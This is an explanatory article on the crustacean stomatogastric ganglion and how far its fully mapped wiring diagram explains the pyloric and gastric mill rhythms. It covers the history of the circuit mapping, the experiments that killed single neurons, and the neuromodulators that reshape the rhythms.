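# The crustacean stomatogastric ganglion: what a fully mapped circuit of about thirty neurons did and did not explain

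## The ganglion, its neurons and its two rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of 26 to 30 nerve cells on the upper side of the stomach in crabs, lobsters and their relatives. It drives the muscles that chew and filter food after the animal has swallowed it. Neurobiologists have studied it for more than fifty years, and by the early 1980s they knew nearly all of its connections. Because few nervous systems have been mapped this thoroughly, the ganglion became a standard system for studying how much a complete wiring diagram explains about what a circuit does.

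Most of the work uses the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*, or the spiny lobster, *Panulirus*. Cell counts below are for the crab.

### The stomach and its nerves

A crab chews food in its stomach with the three internal teeth of the gastric mill, and the pylorus behind the mill filters the food before it reaches the midgut (Gutierrez and Grashow, *Cancer Borealis Stomatogastric Nervous System Dissection*, 2009). In the spiny lobster, around 40 pairs of muscles move these structures (University of Hawaii, *Overview of the Stomatogastric Nervous System*, 2000). The two lateral teeth apparently clamp the food while the medial tooth rasps down and forward over it. In the pylorus, one group of muscles opens a valve, an opposing muscle closes it, and then a sheet of muscle contracts in something like a wave.

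Most neurons in the ganglion are motor neurons, whose axons (output fibres) leave through the nerves and end on stomach muscles. These neurons also connect to one another inside the ganglion, and most of the cells that generate the pattern also deliver it to the muscles. Recordings from the nerves therefore show the activity of the circuit itself.

One input nerve connects the ganglion to the rest of the nervous system. It carries the axons of projection neurons, whose cell bodies lie in other ganglia further forward. The ganglion sits inside an artery, so hormones in the blood can also reach it.

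### Why it keeps firing in a dish

To reach the circuit, Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (*Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, 2022) put each crab on ice for at least twenty minutes, dissected the ganglia and nerves away from the stomach and pinned them out in a dish of chilled saline. They then built a small well of petroleum jelly around a nerve and placed one steel electrode inside it and one outside to record impulses that would normally reach the stomach muscles. The cell bodies are large, up to about a tenth of a millimetre across, so a glass electrode can also be kept inside a single neuron for hours.

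The rhythms continue without a stomach, teeth or food. *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*, a review of neurons that release several transmitters, describes the activity in saline as similar to that in the living animal. A circuit that produces rhythmic output without rhythmic input is called a central pattern generator. Other central pattern generators drive heartbeat in leeches and breathing in mammals.

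The definition rules out only *rhythmic* input. The stomatogastric ganglion still depends on chemical signals from the projection neurons, and blocking those signals stops almost all its bursting. Experimenters therefore leave the forward ganglia attached in most preparations.

### The neurons

*When complex neuronal structures may not matter* (Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) reports that the ganglion of *C. borealis* has 26 or 27 neurons of fourteen types. Every crab has the same types, but the cells' branches look different from one animal to the next, so researchers identify the cells by where their axons go. Each type sends its axons down particular nerves to particular muscles. The experimenter puts an electrode into a cell, checks that each impulse there is matched by one on the expected nerve, and then injects current to see whether this changes the impulses on the nerve.

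Nine neuron types matter for what follows. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* (Otopalik, Lane and colleagues, 2017) lists the types that come in several copies.

| Neuron | Full name | Copies in *C. borealis* | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | anterior burster | 1 | sets the pyloric rhythm, together with PD |
| PD | pyloric dilator | 2 | bursts together with AB |
| LP | lateral pyloric | 1 | fires after PD |
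| PY | pyloric | 5 | fires after LP |
| LG | lateral gastric | 1 | chewing; alternates with DG and Int1 |
| DG | dorsal gastric | 1 | chewing; alternates with LG |
| GM | gastric mill | 4 | chewing; fires late in the LG burst |
| LPG | lateral posterior gastric | 2 | often fires with PD; also a gastric mill motor neuron |
| Int1 | interneuron 1 | 1 | chewing; alternates with LG |

The copy numbers are not quite fixed. There are typically four GM neurons, and *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) gives a range of five to eight PY neurons for the pyloric circuit in general.

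### Bursts, channels and synapses

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane, with the inside negative at rest. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires an action potential, or spike, a brief electrical impulse that runs down the axon. In the rhythms of this ganglion, the voltage swings slowly up and down, and the neuron fires a run of spikes, called a burst, on each upswing. The exact criteria for a burst are a matter of convention. *Neuromodulation to the Rescue*, a study of the chewing rhythm, defines a burst as at least four spikes with gaps of less than a second.

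Ion channels produce these swings. They are protein pores in the membrane that let particular charged atoms through, such as potassium or calcium, and many of them open or close depending on the voltage. The current through all the channels of one type is

I = g(V − E)

Here V is the membrane voltage and g is the conductance, a measure of how easily current passes. E is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the current through those channels is zero and changes direction. The current always pushes V towards E.

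Anwar and colleagues gave the LP neuron an artificial inhibitory input with a peak conductance of 0.5 microsiemens and a reversal potential of −80 millivolts. If the neuron is at −50 millivolts, the peak current is 0.5 × (−50 + 80) = 15 nanoamperes, which flows outwards and makes the inside of the cell more negative. At −80 millivolts, the same conductance produces no current. The effect of a conductance therefore depends on the cell's voltage at that moment, which depends on every other conductance in the cell.

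For a voltage-dependent channel, g itself varies as channels open and close. Its ceiling, when all the channels of that type are open, is the maximal conductance. For several potassium currents in LP, Anwar and colleagues fitted the curve

g = g_max / (1 + exp(−(V − V_half)/k))

where g_max is the maximal conductance, V_half is the voltage at which g reaches half of g_max, and k sets how gradually the channels open as the voltage rises. Other things equal, a neuron with twice as many channels of one type has twice the maximal conductance for it. Two neurons can thus have the same list of channel types and still behave differently. When modellers build this circuit on a computer, maximal conductances are the main numbers they adjust.

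Neurons in the ganglion affect one another through chemical and electrical synapses. At an inhibitory chemical synapse, one neuron releases a transmitter (here glutamate or acetylcholine) that opens channels in the next neuron. Those channels have a strongly negative reversal potential (E), so they pull the receiving neuron away from its firing threshold. Transmitter release in this ganglion is mostly graded, meaning that it increases smoothly with the sending neuron's voltage and does not need spikes. At an electrical synapse, proteins form pores that join the two cells directly, and current flows without a transmitter from the cell at the higher voltage to the cell at the lower one. Strong electrical coupling makes the two neurons' voltages rise and fall together. Some of these junctions pass current more easily in one direction than the other.

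All the chemical synapses in the pyloric circuit are inhibitory, according to *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*. The LP and PY neurons still fire, partly because their membrane currents make them rebound after inhibition ends.

### The pyloric rhythm

The pyloric rhythm, the faster of the two, repeats about once a second and normally runs continuously in a preparation with its inputs attached. AB and the two PD neurons form its pacemaker kernel. Strong electrical synapses connect them, and they burst together. While they burst, they inhibit LP and PY. When they stop, LP recovers and fires first, PY follows, and then the kernel bursts again.

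The kernel inhibits both LP and PY, so the list of its connections doesn't explain why LP fires before PY. Part of the explanation lies in the properties of the cells themselves. The University of Hawaii overview describes an experiment that gave a lobster LP neuron and a PY neuron the same excitation after a period of inhibition. Deeper inhibition lengthened the delay before firing much more in PY than in LP, apparently because of a potassium conductance that shuts off slowly. PY neurons in the lobster also inhibit LP, which helps keep the two bursts separate.

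### The gastric mill rhythm

The gastric mill rhythm, which drives chewing, is intermittent and slower than the pyloric rhythm, with a period of about 5 to 15 seconds. Experimenters usually have to start it by stimulating projection neurons or a sensory pathway that excites them. Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, saw it start in four of ten preparations before they stimulated anything.

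At the core of the gastric mill circuit, LG and Int1 inhibit each other, so one is silent while the other fires. Such a pair is called a half-centre oscillator. DG bursts in alternation with LG, and the GM neurons start firing towards the end of the LG burst. In the lobster, LG helps close the lateral teeth and LPG opens them, while GM moves the medial tooth forward and DG pulls it back.

The pyloric rhythm influences the timing of the gastric mill rhythm. AB inhibits Int1 once per pyloric cycle, which briefly frees LG from Int1's inhibition, and LG tends to begin its burst in one of these windows. As a result, one gastric mill cycle tends to last a whole number of pyloric cycles; in one recording, Powell and colleagues found a ratio close to ten. The gastric mill rhythm does not require this coupling, since at 11 °C it still runs when an experimenter silences the pyloric pacemaker.

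### Phase and duty cycle

The pyloric rhythm may have a period of 0.8 seconds in one crab and 1.5 seconds in another, so researchers express times as fractions of the cycle to make them easier to compare. By convention, the cycle begins with the first spike of the PD burst. An event's phase is its delay from that spike divided by the period, and a neuron's duty cycle is the length of its burst divided by the period.

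In a hypothetical cycle lasting 1.5 seconds, PD fires from 0 to 0.30 seconds, LP from 0.60 to 0.90, and PY from 0.90 to 1.35.

- PD has a duty cycle of 0.30/1.5 = 0.20.
- LP starts at phase 0.60/1.5 = 0.40 and stops at phase 0.60, with a duty cycle of 0.20.
- PY starts at phase 0.60 and stops at phase 0.90, with a duty cycle of 0.30.

If the rhythm sped up to one cycle per second and kept these phases, LP would start at 0.40 seconds instead of 0.60. Real crabs come close to this. Anwar and colleagues found that delays grew in proportion to the period across their preparations, while phases did not correlate with it. Researchers can therefore count two animals with different periods as having the same rhythm. In this field, "the same output" usually means similar phases and duty cycles, and often a similar period too.

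### Neuromodulators

A neuromodulator is a chemical signal that changes the properties of neurons and synapses for seconds to hours. A laboratory at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) lists dopamine, serotonin and many neuropeptides among those that act on the ganglion. These neuromodulators alter how ion channels open and close and how strong the synapses are. In the equation above, they change g but not which neurons connect to which.

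### Degeneracy

In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different components produce the same output. It is easy to confuse with redundancy, in which identical parts back each other up. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares a boat with twin engines, which are redundant, to one with sails and oars, which are degenerate. Sails and oars can each move the boat, but they work differently and fail under different conditions.

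A second PD neuron is closer to redundancy than to degeneracy. Degeneracy in this ganglion would mean that one crab's LP neuron has a large potassium conductance and weak synapses, another's has a small conductance and strong synapses, and both fire at phase 0.40. Someone who recorded only the rhythm could not tell the two circuits apart.

The average conductances of many working circuits need not describe a circuit that works. Bernard imagines an imprecise machine for computing the square root of 4, which returns values near 2 on some runs and near −2 on others. The mean of its answers is about 0, which is not a square root of 4.

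### Why this circuit is a fair test

The University of Hawaii overview attributes the ganglion's appeal to its small number of cells and the hope that researchers could characterise every cell and interaction, then work out what each contributes. Few other circuits are as well suited to this, because a researcher who measures LP in one crab can measure it in the next and be certain it is the same type of cell. The output is also unusually easy to measure. A pyloric rhythm can be described by a period and a handful of phases, which an electrode on a nerve can measure to within milliseconds, whereas a circuit for memory or mood has no agreed readout.

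The early investigators started with the wiring. Eve Marder of Brandeis University, who has studied the ganglion since that period, recalls in *Understanding Brains* (2015) that they already regarded a connectivity diagram as "absolutely necessary" for understanding how a circuit behaves over time. She still agrees, but adds that the diagram is only a starting point.

If a full list of parts and connections can't explain how 26 cells produce a clean, repeating output, it would be surprising if such a list were enough for a circuit of millions. Success in explaining the ganglion would be weaker evidence about other circuits, because a small motor circuit built largely on inhibition and graded transmitter release might be simpler to explain than most of the brain.

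## Mapping the connections and finding the pacemaker, 1972 to 1982

The lobster stomatogastric ganglion was still a new preparation in the summer of 1970, when Allen Selverston of the University of California, San Diego, introduced it to his student Eve Marder, as Azvolinsky recounts in *Circuit Dynamo*. By 1982, researchers had mapped most of the pyloric wiring and knew which neuron sets the pace. Most of the experiments used spiny lobsters, which have the same main pyloric cell types as the crab. This section also covers two more pyloric motor neurons, the ventricular dilator (VD) and the inferior cardiac neuron (IC).

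### Recording from nerves and muscles

Hartline and Maynard (1975), in *Motor patterns in the stomatogastric ganglion*, reported experiments from the summer of 1968 at the Bermuda Biological Station. In some lobsters they cut a window in the shell and placed fine wires in the stomach muscles. In others they spent up to six hours freeing the ganglion and its nerves, then hung the nerve branches on silver hooks and recorded from several at once. Neither method required entering a cell. PD, LP and PY fired in the same order in both preparations, so the order did not depend on sensory feedback from the stomach.

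With the stomach in place, the pyloric rhythm ran at about one cycle per second. To get the same rate from the isolated ganglion, Hartline and Maynard usually had to shock the input nerve ten times a second for several seconds, and the rhythm slowed again over the next half minute.

These recordings already suggested where the pacemaker was. The PD neurons sometimes burst while the other pyloric motor neurons were silent, but LP and PY never burst alone. In one case LP and PY alternated while PD was mostly inactive, though nobody was recording from AB.

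Hartline and Maynard also used a cruder test for connections, shocking a nerve so that impulses travelled backwards along the axons into the ganglion. Shocks to the PD axons inhibited LP, and shocks to the LP axon inhibited PD. A positive result shows that one cell influences another but not by what route. A negative result shows even less, because the test can miss real connections. Mulloney and Selverston had reported in the title of a 1972 paper that such backward impulses "fail to demonstrate known interactions between neurons".

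### Electrodes inside two cells at once

Maynard's "Simpler Networks" (1972) drew on recordings from electrodes inside the neurons. Hartline and Maynard took their wiring diagram of the pyloric circuit from that work and cited recordings of slow voltage swings inside the PD neurons as further support for a pacemaker there. Mulloney and Selverston published intracellular studies of the chewing neurons in 1974, and Maynard and Selverston covered the pyloric system in 1975.

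To test for a connection, the experimenter puts one electrode in neuron A and another in neuron B, injects current into A to make it fire, and watches B's voltage. If A inhibits B through a chemical synapse, a small dip in B's voltage follows each spike in A after a short, constant delay. Testing every pair of thirty neurons in both directions would take 30 × 29 = 870 tests, although copies of the same cell type reduce the work considerably. Because transmitter release in this ganglion is mostly graded, looking only for dips after spikes can miss a connection. The experimenter also has to raise A's voltage smoothly, without spikes, and see whether B's voltage falls.

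It is harder to show that a connection is direct. Marder (1984), in *Roles for electrical coupling in neural circuits*, describes the standard tests. Saline with little calcium blocks chemical transmission, so an effect that persists in it must be electrical. Saline with extra calcium raises firing thresholds, which makes a neuron between A and B less likely to fire and pass the signal on. The delay between the spike and the dip is another clue, because each additional chemical synapse lengthens it.

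None of these tests reliably reveals an intermediate neuron that is electrically coupled to A or B, because current crosses an electrical synapse almost at once and needs neither calcium nor a spike to do so. In the leech, for example, researchers thought that touch-sensing cells had a direct electrical connection to a neuron called the S cell, and the connection survived a block of chemical transmission. Muller and Scott (1981) then stained both cells and found that they never touch. Two small neurons sit between them, and when Muller and Scott killed those two, the connection disappeared.

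The pyloric pacemaker kernel posed the same problem. The voltages of AB and the two PD neurons rise and fall together, so an experimenter who drives one of these neurons also drives the others. When the kernel bursts and LP's voltage falls, the inhibition could come from AB, PD or both. Each LP spike produces a voltage dip in both AB and PD, but LP could be inhibiting only one of them or both. With three possibilities in each direction, the same recordings are consistent with nine wiring diagrams.

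### One pyloric cycle, step by step

The 1975 diagram does not resolve that ambiguity and represents the kernel as a unit. In it, PD inhibits LP and PY, LP inhibits PD and weakly inhibits PY, and PY inhibits only LP. Hartline and Maynard used the diagram to explain the cycle.

1. AB and the two PD neurons burst together. They inhibit LP and PY, which fall silent.
2. The kernel's burst ends abruptly. LP stays silent for another 100 to 200 milliseconds.
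3. LP recovers first and fires a burst. It holds the PD neurons off and delays PY through its weak inhibition.
4. The PY neurons recover, overcome LP's inhibition and burst. They inhibit LP, whose burst ends.
5. With LP silent, the PD neurons are free of inhibition, and the kernel bursts again.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on postinhibitory rebound, the firing that follows the end of inhibition. Inhibition makes the cell's voltage more negative, which opens some channels that carry inward current and lets others recover from inactivation so they can open later. When the inhibition stops, the inward current raises the cell's voltage above its resting level and, if the current is large enough, above the firing threshold. Hartline and Maynard saw rebound in the chewing neurons too. Strong stimulation of the input nerve suppressed several of them, and nearly all fired a prolonged discharge when moderate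 stimulation stopped.

LP fires before PY partly because PY recovers more slowly from deep inhibition, as the lobster experiment in the previous section showed, and partly because LP then inhibits PY. The same ganglia, with the same connections, did not always keep this order. At low excitation, PD and LP sometimes alternated while PY stayed silent. Just after stimulation of the input nerve, PY sometimes fired before LP or in the middle of LP's burst.

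The PD neurons could burst while LP and PY were silent, so the rhythm does not need steps 3 to 5. It therefore does not depend on a closed loop with no pacemaker, in which each group's burst leads to the next, although the five steps alone might allow one. LP's inhibition of the kernel can alter the timing of the next burst, but the kernel bursts without it.

*Pattern generation in the lobster (Panulirus) stomatogastric ganglion. II. Pyloric network simulation* (Hartline, 1979) tested the scheme with a computer model of three cell types: LP, PY and a combined PD/AB. The test was fairly demanding because Hartline calculated most of the model's numbers from experiments and estimated others. He mostly avoided tuning them to match the rhythm, which can produce the right order for the wrong reasons. The first run produced the order PD, LP, PY, the gap between the PD and LP bursts, and a substantial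 PY burst that an earlier model had failed to reproduce. Still, the model needed measured properties of cells and synapses as well as the list of connections, and because it combined AB and PD, it could not separate their roles.

### Killing one neuron at a time

To separate them, experimenters had to remove one and keep the other. Holding a neuron's voltage down with an electrode is often not enough, particularly when coupled neighbours feed current into it. In the leech, researchers killed single cells by injecting a protein-digesting enzyme, but each cell took 12 to 24 hours to die, and an excised ganglion may not last that long.

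Miller and Selverston introduced a faster way to kill single neurons in 1979, using the lobster ganglion. They injected a fluorescent dye, Lucifer Yellow, into one neuron, let it spread for a few minutes and then lit the ganglion with intense blue light, which killed the dyed cell. The procedure takes less than an hour, including time to wash out the transmitter and ions that the dying cell releases. It works in this ganglion because the tissue is easy to illuminate and Lucifer Yellow does not cross its electrical synapses. In animals where the dye does cross, the light may also kill neighbouring cells.

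Miller and Selverston used this method to find the pacemaker. In ganglia cut off from outside input, they killed both PD neurons, and AB kept bursting. When they killed AB instead, the PD neurons fired steadily rather than in bursts. Under these conditions, then, the slow voltage swings that earlier recordings had found in PD came largely from AB, through the electrical synapses between them.

Eisen and Marder (1982) showed that AB alone makes the synapse through which the kernel's burst inhibits VD. After they killed AB, exciting PD no longer inhibited VD, but exciting AB still did after they killed PD in other preparations. Researchers had presumed that the PD neurons were responsible because they had recorded from coupled cells, where driving PD also drove AB.

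LP inhibits the PD neurons directly, but it inhibits AB only through the electrical synapse between PD and AB. LP spikes produce voltage dips in both AB and PD, slightly smaller and slower in AB, and researchers had assumed that both were direct. But LP still inhibited PD with AB dead, and no longer inhibited AB with the PD neurons dead. Marder concludes that although AB largely sets the frequency of the rhythm, all feedback from the rest of the pyloric circuit reaches it through its electrical connections with PD and VD.

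Killing a neuron is irreversible, so the experimenter cannot restore it and check that the original behaviour returns. It also removes all of the neuron's effects at once. An AB neuron without its PD partners no longer loses current to them, so its bursts in isolation may differ from its bursts in the circuit. If an effect survives, it could still pass through another coupled neuron that is still alive, although this is less of a concern in a ganglion of about thirty known cells than in most nervous tissue.

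The identity of the pacemaker also depends on the chemistry of the saline. After Marder and Eisen killed the AB neuron, the PD neurons only fired steadily in plain saline. Adding pilocarpine, a drug that acts on one class of acetylcholine receptor, made them produce long, slow bursts without AB.

### Fast and slow inhibition

The removal experiments also showed that AB and PD, the two parts of the kernel, inhibit LP and PY in different ways. AB releases glutamate, which causes a rapid dip in voltage, and PD releases acetylcholine, which causes a slow one. Different ions carry the two currents, which have different reversal potentials. In an intact ganglion, the two dips combine in LP and PY, with the early part coming from AB and the late part from PD.

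If PD contributes the late part, making PD release more transmitter should prolong the inhibition and delay PY, while making it release less should let PY fire sooner. Eisen and Marder found two ways to change PD without directly affecting PY. Stimulating the inferior ventricular nerve slowly raised the voltage of the PD neurons, and dopamine inhibited them.

Both predictions held. After nerve stimulation, the inhibition in PY lasted longer and PY fired later in the cycle, while in dopamine the inhibition was shorter and PY fired earlier. The shift in PY's average phase was statistically significant. This is probably the best evidence that the two-transmitter account explains something about the working rhythm, because Eisen and Marder shifted PY's timing in both directions while the cells were alive and their connections intact.

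A diagram that showed the kernel only as one unit with one inhibitory line to PY would give no obvious reason why exciting PD should delay PY. Splitting the kernel in two and labelling each synapse with its transmitter and speed explains the delay.

### Selverston's doubts

In the middle of these successes, Selverston published *Are central pattern generators understandable?* (1980). He thought certain features of these circuits made it unlikely that the techniques of the day would ever give a complete understanding of any but the simplest.

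He proposed that researchers first identify and characterise every element of the circuit, then specify the synaptic connections between them, and then use that list of connections to analyse how the synapses behave and interact. Synapses are nonlinear, so doubling the voltage of the sending cell may not double the effect, and the combined effect of two synapses may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

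He thought the main obstacle came at the start, when experimenters could not find and characterise all the interneurons in a central pattern generator. He also thought descriptive data were usually too shallow to test a specific model, so researchers invented explanations case by case, and most of these turned out to be wrong. Models had added little because they made too many assumptions. He blamed this mostly on the poor and incomplete data that experimentalists gave the modellers, and less on the simulations themselves.

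The journal printed commentaries alongside the article. Peter Getting, who studied the swimming circuit of the sea slug *Tritonia*, titled his *Central pattern generators can be understood*. Grillner (1980) asked *Can mammalian pattern generators be understood?* Selverston gave his reply a milder title than his article, *Toward understanding central pattern generators*.

The stomatogastric ganglion largely escapes his main objection because experimenters can identify nearly all its cells, so few interneurons remain to be found. The second part of his strategy was also nearly complete for the pyloric circuit by 1982, ten years after Maynard's paper. His complaint about models does apply here. Hartline's simulation got the firing order right from mostly measured values, but it merged AB and PD, which the removal experiments then showed to differ in bursting, transmitter and connections. A model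 can evidently reproduce the firing order without the distinction that explains how PY's timing shifts.

That left the third part, which requires knowing the strength and time course of every synapse and the membrane properties of every cell. The 2004 search through about twenty million model circuits, described in a later section, varied values of this kind.

### What the diagram leaves open

A wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected and whether each connection is inhibitory or electrical, but usually not how strong it is. The visible size of a synapse is a poor measure of its strength. *Rare and spatially segregated release sites mediate a synaptic interaction* describes a search in the European lobster for the chemical synapse between PD and LP, one of the connections that shape the pyloric rhythm. Under the microscope, the two neurons came close together in only two zones, both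 in a restricted part of their branches.

Strength matters most where two connections oppose each other. AB inhibits VD through a chemical synapse and is also electrically coupled to it. When AB's voltage rises, the electrical synapse pulls VD up while the chemical synapse pushes it down. Ignoring delays, AB excites VD on balance when

g_el (V_AB − V_VD) > g_syn (V_VD − E)

Here g_el is the conductance of the electrical synapse, g_syn is that of the chemical synapse, and E is the chemical synapse's reversal potential.

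In a hypothetical case, AB is at −30 millivolts, VD is at −50, and the chemical synapse's reversal potential, E, is −70. The electrical synapse, with a conductance g_el of 0.1 microsiemens, passes 0.1 × 20 = 2 nanoamperes into VD. Two values of the chemical synapse's conductance, g_syn, then give opposite results with the same wiring diagram. If g_syn is 0.05 microsiemens, the chemical synapse draws out 0.05 × 20 = 1 nanoampere, so VD moves towards firing along with AB. If g_syn is 0.15, it draws out 3 nanoamperes, and AB's burst inhibits VD.

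In 1981, Mulloney, Perkel and Budelli used a computer model to simulate a pair of neurons connected by both an electrical and a chemical synapse. The neurons tended to fire together when the electrical synapse was strong and the chemical one weak, and out of phase when the strengths were reversed. When both synapses were weak, the neurons' relative timing drifted.

The real VD neuron's firing covers much of this range, from in phase with the kernel to in antiphase. Hartline and Maynard had already noticed that a weakly active VD fired more or less alongside PD, while a more active one often developed a gap during the later part of the PD burst. They knew from Maynard's work that AB inhibits VD, but in at least one preparation AB burst without producing the gap. Killing AB was a cleaner test because it removed the inhibitory synapse but left VD's coupling to PD in place. VD's firing then shifted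 as expected from the circuit. Marder considered it likely but unproved that inputs to AB control VD's timing in the intact circuit.

LP and PY inhibit each other through chemical synapses and also share an electrical synapse that passes current more easily in one direction. A rise in LP's voltage can therefore raise a PY neuron's voltage through the electrical synapse while lowering it through the chemical one. The balance between these effects may differ when PY's voltage rises and LP responds.

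One neuron can also affect another by several routes. PD inhibits IC directly, and it also inhibits LP, which is electrically coupled to IC, so a fall in LP's voltage lowers IC's too. PD's effects on PY oppose each other, because PD inhibits PY directly but also silences LP, which inhibits PY. PY is silent during a kernel burst, so the direct inhibition evidently has the stronger effect, which the list of connections alone would not have shown.

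Marder gives a crayfish example of an obvious connection that turned out to matter little. Giant nerve fibres trigger the animal's escape by exciting the motor neurons that flex its tail. They connect to those motor neurons both directly and through an electrically coupled cell called the segmental giant. Roberts and colleagues (1982) measured both routes and found that the direct connection is functionally weak and that virtually all the normal excitation goes through the segmental giant.

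More accurate measurements of each synapse might not have been enough to explain the chewing rhythm. Hartline and Maynard rarely saw the rhythm in an isolated ganglion. In one lobster, they cut the input nerve while the gastric mill was running. The cut left every connection between the chewing neurons in place, but the muscles went through only a couple more cycles before the rhythm disappeared. Mulloney and Selverston, and later Hartline, obtained the rhythm from isolated ganglia of a related species, but not reliably.

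## Neuromodulators: one wiring diagram, many rhythms

The pyloric rhythm survives the loss of the input nerve better than the chewing rhythm does. Experimenters cut or blocked this nerve for decades before anyone measured the effect on the crab's pyloric rhythm in a large sample.

### Cutting off the input

Decentralization removes the projection neurons' input to the ganglion by cutting the input nerve or blocking its impulses. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, compared the pyloric rhythm before and after decentralization in 115 crab preparations. The average rate fell from 1.2 cycles per second to 0.52 within half an hour. Every preparation slowed, but only nine stopped. The results looked the same whether experimenters cut the nerve or blocked it with tetrodotoxin, which prevents spikes, so damage from the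 cut probably doesn't explain the slowing.

Hamood and colleagues attribute the impression, left by many papers, that decentralization routinely silences the crab's pyloric rhythm to the choice of examples. The effect of an excitatory peptide is easiest to see in a ganglion that has gone quiet, so published figures tended to show quiet ones. The count also depends on what qualifies as a rhythm. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz, 2024) reports no pyloric rhythm in 7 of 19 crab preparations after decentralization, but its criteria also excluded preparations in which PD burst only intermittently or fired no more than two spikes per burst.

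Decentralization changed the phases too. With the inputs attached, the phase at which LP started firing had almost no correlation with the frequency of the rhythm (0.06). Half an hour after decentralization, the correlation was 0.83, and LP fired earlier in the cycle in slower preparations. Hamood and colleagues explain that the pacemaker's burst can't keep lengthening in proportion to the cycle. If a 0.3-second burst in a 1.5-second cycle grows only to 0.5 seconds in a 4-second cycle, it ends at phase 0.125 instead of 0.20, and LP can recover earlier in the cycle. The constant phases that let researchers treat fast and slow crabs as having the same rhythm therefore depend partly on the modulatory input, or at least on the speeds it maintains.

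Other species respond differently. In the American lobster, according to *Mutual Suppression of Proximal and Distal Axonal Spike Initiation*, LP and the other follower neurons fall silent while AB and PD continue at 0.1 to 0.4 cycles per second. Laboratories also disagree about whether the crab's rhythm recovers over the following days, which the later section on feedback rules discusses.

### Adding one substance at a time

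Decentralization removes many substances at once. By 1989, researchers had identified twelve transmitters in the more than 100 axons that reach the ganglion and expected to find more. In the 1980s, several laboratories began adding these substances back one by one.

In *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks*, Harris-Warrick describes a series of such experiments that he and his colleague Flamm did on the lobster's pyloric circuit. They first recorded the rhythm with all inputs attached. They then blocked impulses in the input nerve by surrounding part of it with a sucrose solution, and the rhythm stopped. Finally, they added dopamine, octopamine or serotonin to the saline over the ganglion. All three are amines, small molecules that act as neuromodulators in many animals. Each restarted the rhythm, but the three rhythms differed in frequency, in which neurons took part,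 and in how intensely and at what phase those neurons fired.

To find out why, Flamm and Harris-Warrick isolated each type of neuron by killing its neighbours or blocking its synapses with drugs, then applied the amines again. Nearly every neuron responded directly to all three. Dopamine made AB burst, silenced PD and VD, and made LP, PY and IC fire steadily, so its excitatory effect on LP would not have predicted its effect on PD.

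Even a complete table of how each cell type responds to each neuromodulator would not predict the rhythm without the connections between the cells. In the lobster, the peptide proctolin makes the AB neuron burst but has no direct effect on three neurons electrically coupled to AB. Those three still slow the rhythm because they draw current from AB on every cycle. When an experimenter removes them, AB bursts faster.

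Modulators also change the synapses. The connection from PD to IC combines weak chemical inhibition with weak electrical coupling, which have opposing effects. Johnson and Harris-Warrick blocked spikes and removed the other inputs to the two cells. Raising PD's voltage then raised IC's voltage in dopamine, which weakens the chemical inhibition, and lowered it in octopamine, which strengthens the inhibition. The opposite outcomes calculated earlier for AB and VD, from one diagram and two values of g_syn, were hypothetical, but here two natural substances produce the same kind of reversal in living cells.

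Bathing a ganglion in an amine only crudely imitates what happens in the animal, because it exposes every cell to the same dose for minutes at a time. Harris-Warrick answers this objection with experiments on the gastropyloric receptor (GPR) neurons, which respond to stretch in the stomach muscles and release both serotonin and acetylcholine. Stimulating a GPR neuron changed DG's response to a brief pulse of current from a small rise in voltage to a long burst. It could also start or strengthen bursting in AB for several minutes. The responses to the released serotonin resembled those in the bath experiments, although some cells responded only to serotonin and one only to acetylcholine.

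The more general claim that every modulator has its own characteristic rhythm is less secure. *Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets results in functional overlap* compares three peptides in the crab and reports that differences between animals complicate the claim. A peptide's characteristic rhythm has to stand out from the variation among crabs given the same peptide. The three peptides also activate the same current, so there was good reason to expect their effects to overlap.

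### Six substances, one current

Golowasch and Marder identified this current in *Proctolin activates an inward current whose voltage dependence is modified* (1992). They used a voltage clamp, an amplifier that holds a neuron at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. Researchers now call the current I_MI, for modulator-activated inward current. Its reversal potential is about 0 millivolts, and sodium carries at least part of the current.

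I_MI is largest near the threshold for firing and shrinks at more negative voltages. If its conductance were fixed, the inward current would instead grow steadily as the cell became more negative, because V would move further from E. Suppose, with made-up values, that E is 0 and g is 0.05 microsiemens at −40 millivolts. The current is then 0.05 × (−40 − 0) = −2 nanoamperes, where the minus sign means inward. At −80 millivolts the same conductance would pass −4 nanoamperes, but if g has dropped to 0.01 microsiemens, the current is only −0.8 nanoamperes. Calcium outside the cell evidently causes this drop in conductance. When Golowasch and Marder removed it, the current grew and its graph against voltage became a straight line.

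Because of this shape, I_MI has little effect on a strongly inhibited neuron. As the neuron recovers and its voltage climbs towards threshold, the current grows and amplifies the rise that starts a burst.

Swensen and Marder (2000), in *Multiple Peptides Converge to Activate the Same Voltage-Dependent Current*, compared proctolin with four other peptides and pilocarpine, the drug that had made the lobster's PD neurons burst without AB. In the crab's LP neuron, all six substances produced an inward current with the same current-voltage curve, and lowering extracellular calcium straightened the curve in the same way for each.

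Two different sets of channels could still have produced similar currents. So Swensen and Marder held LP at −40 millivolts and bathed it in enough of the peptide CabTRP to activate nearly all the current that CabTRP could produce. They then added a puff of proctolin. If proctolin opened separate channels, its current should have added to the first. It added almost nothing, and the same happened when they reversed the order, though they ran only three trials each way. The peptides have very different structures and probably bind to different receptors, whose signals converge inside the cell to act on the same channels.

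Substances that switch on the same current can affect the circuit differently, largely because they act on different neurons. LP responded to all six substances, while VD responded to four, but not to crustacean cardioactive peptide (CCAP) or red pigment-concentrating hormone (RPCH). Proctolin therefore excites both LP and VD directly, while CCAP excites LP directly and affects VD only through the neurons connected to it. The difference comes from how receptors are distributed among the neurons, which a wiring diagram does not show.

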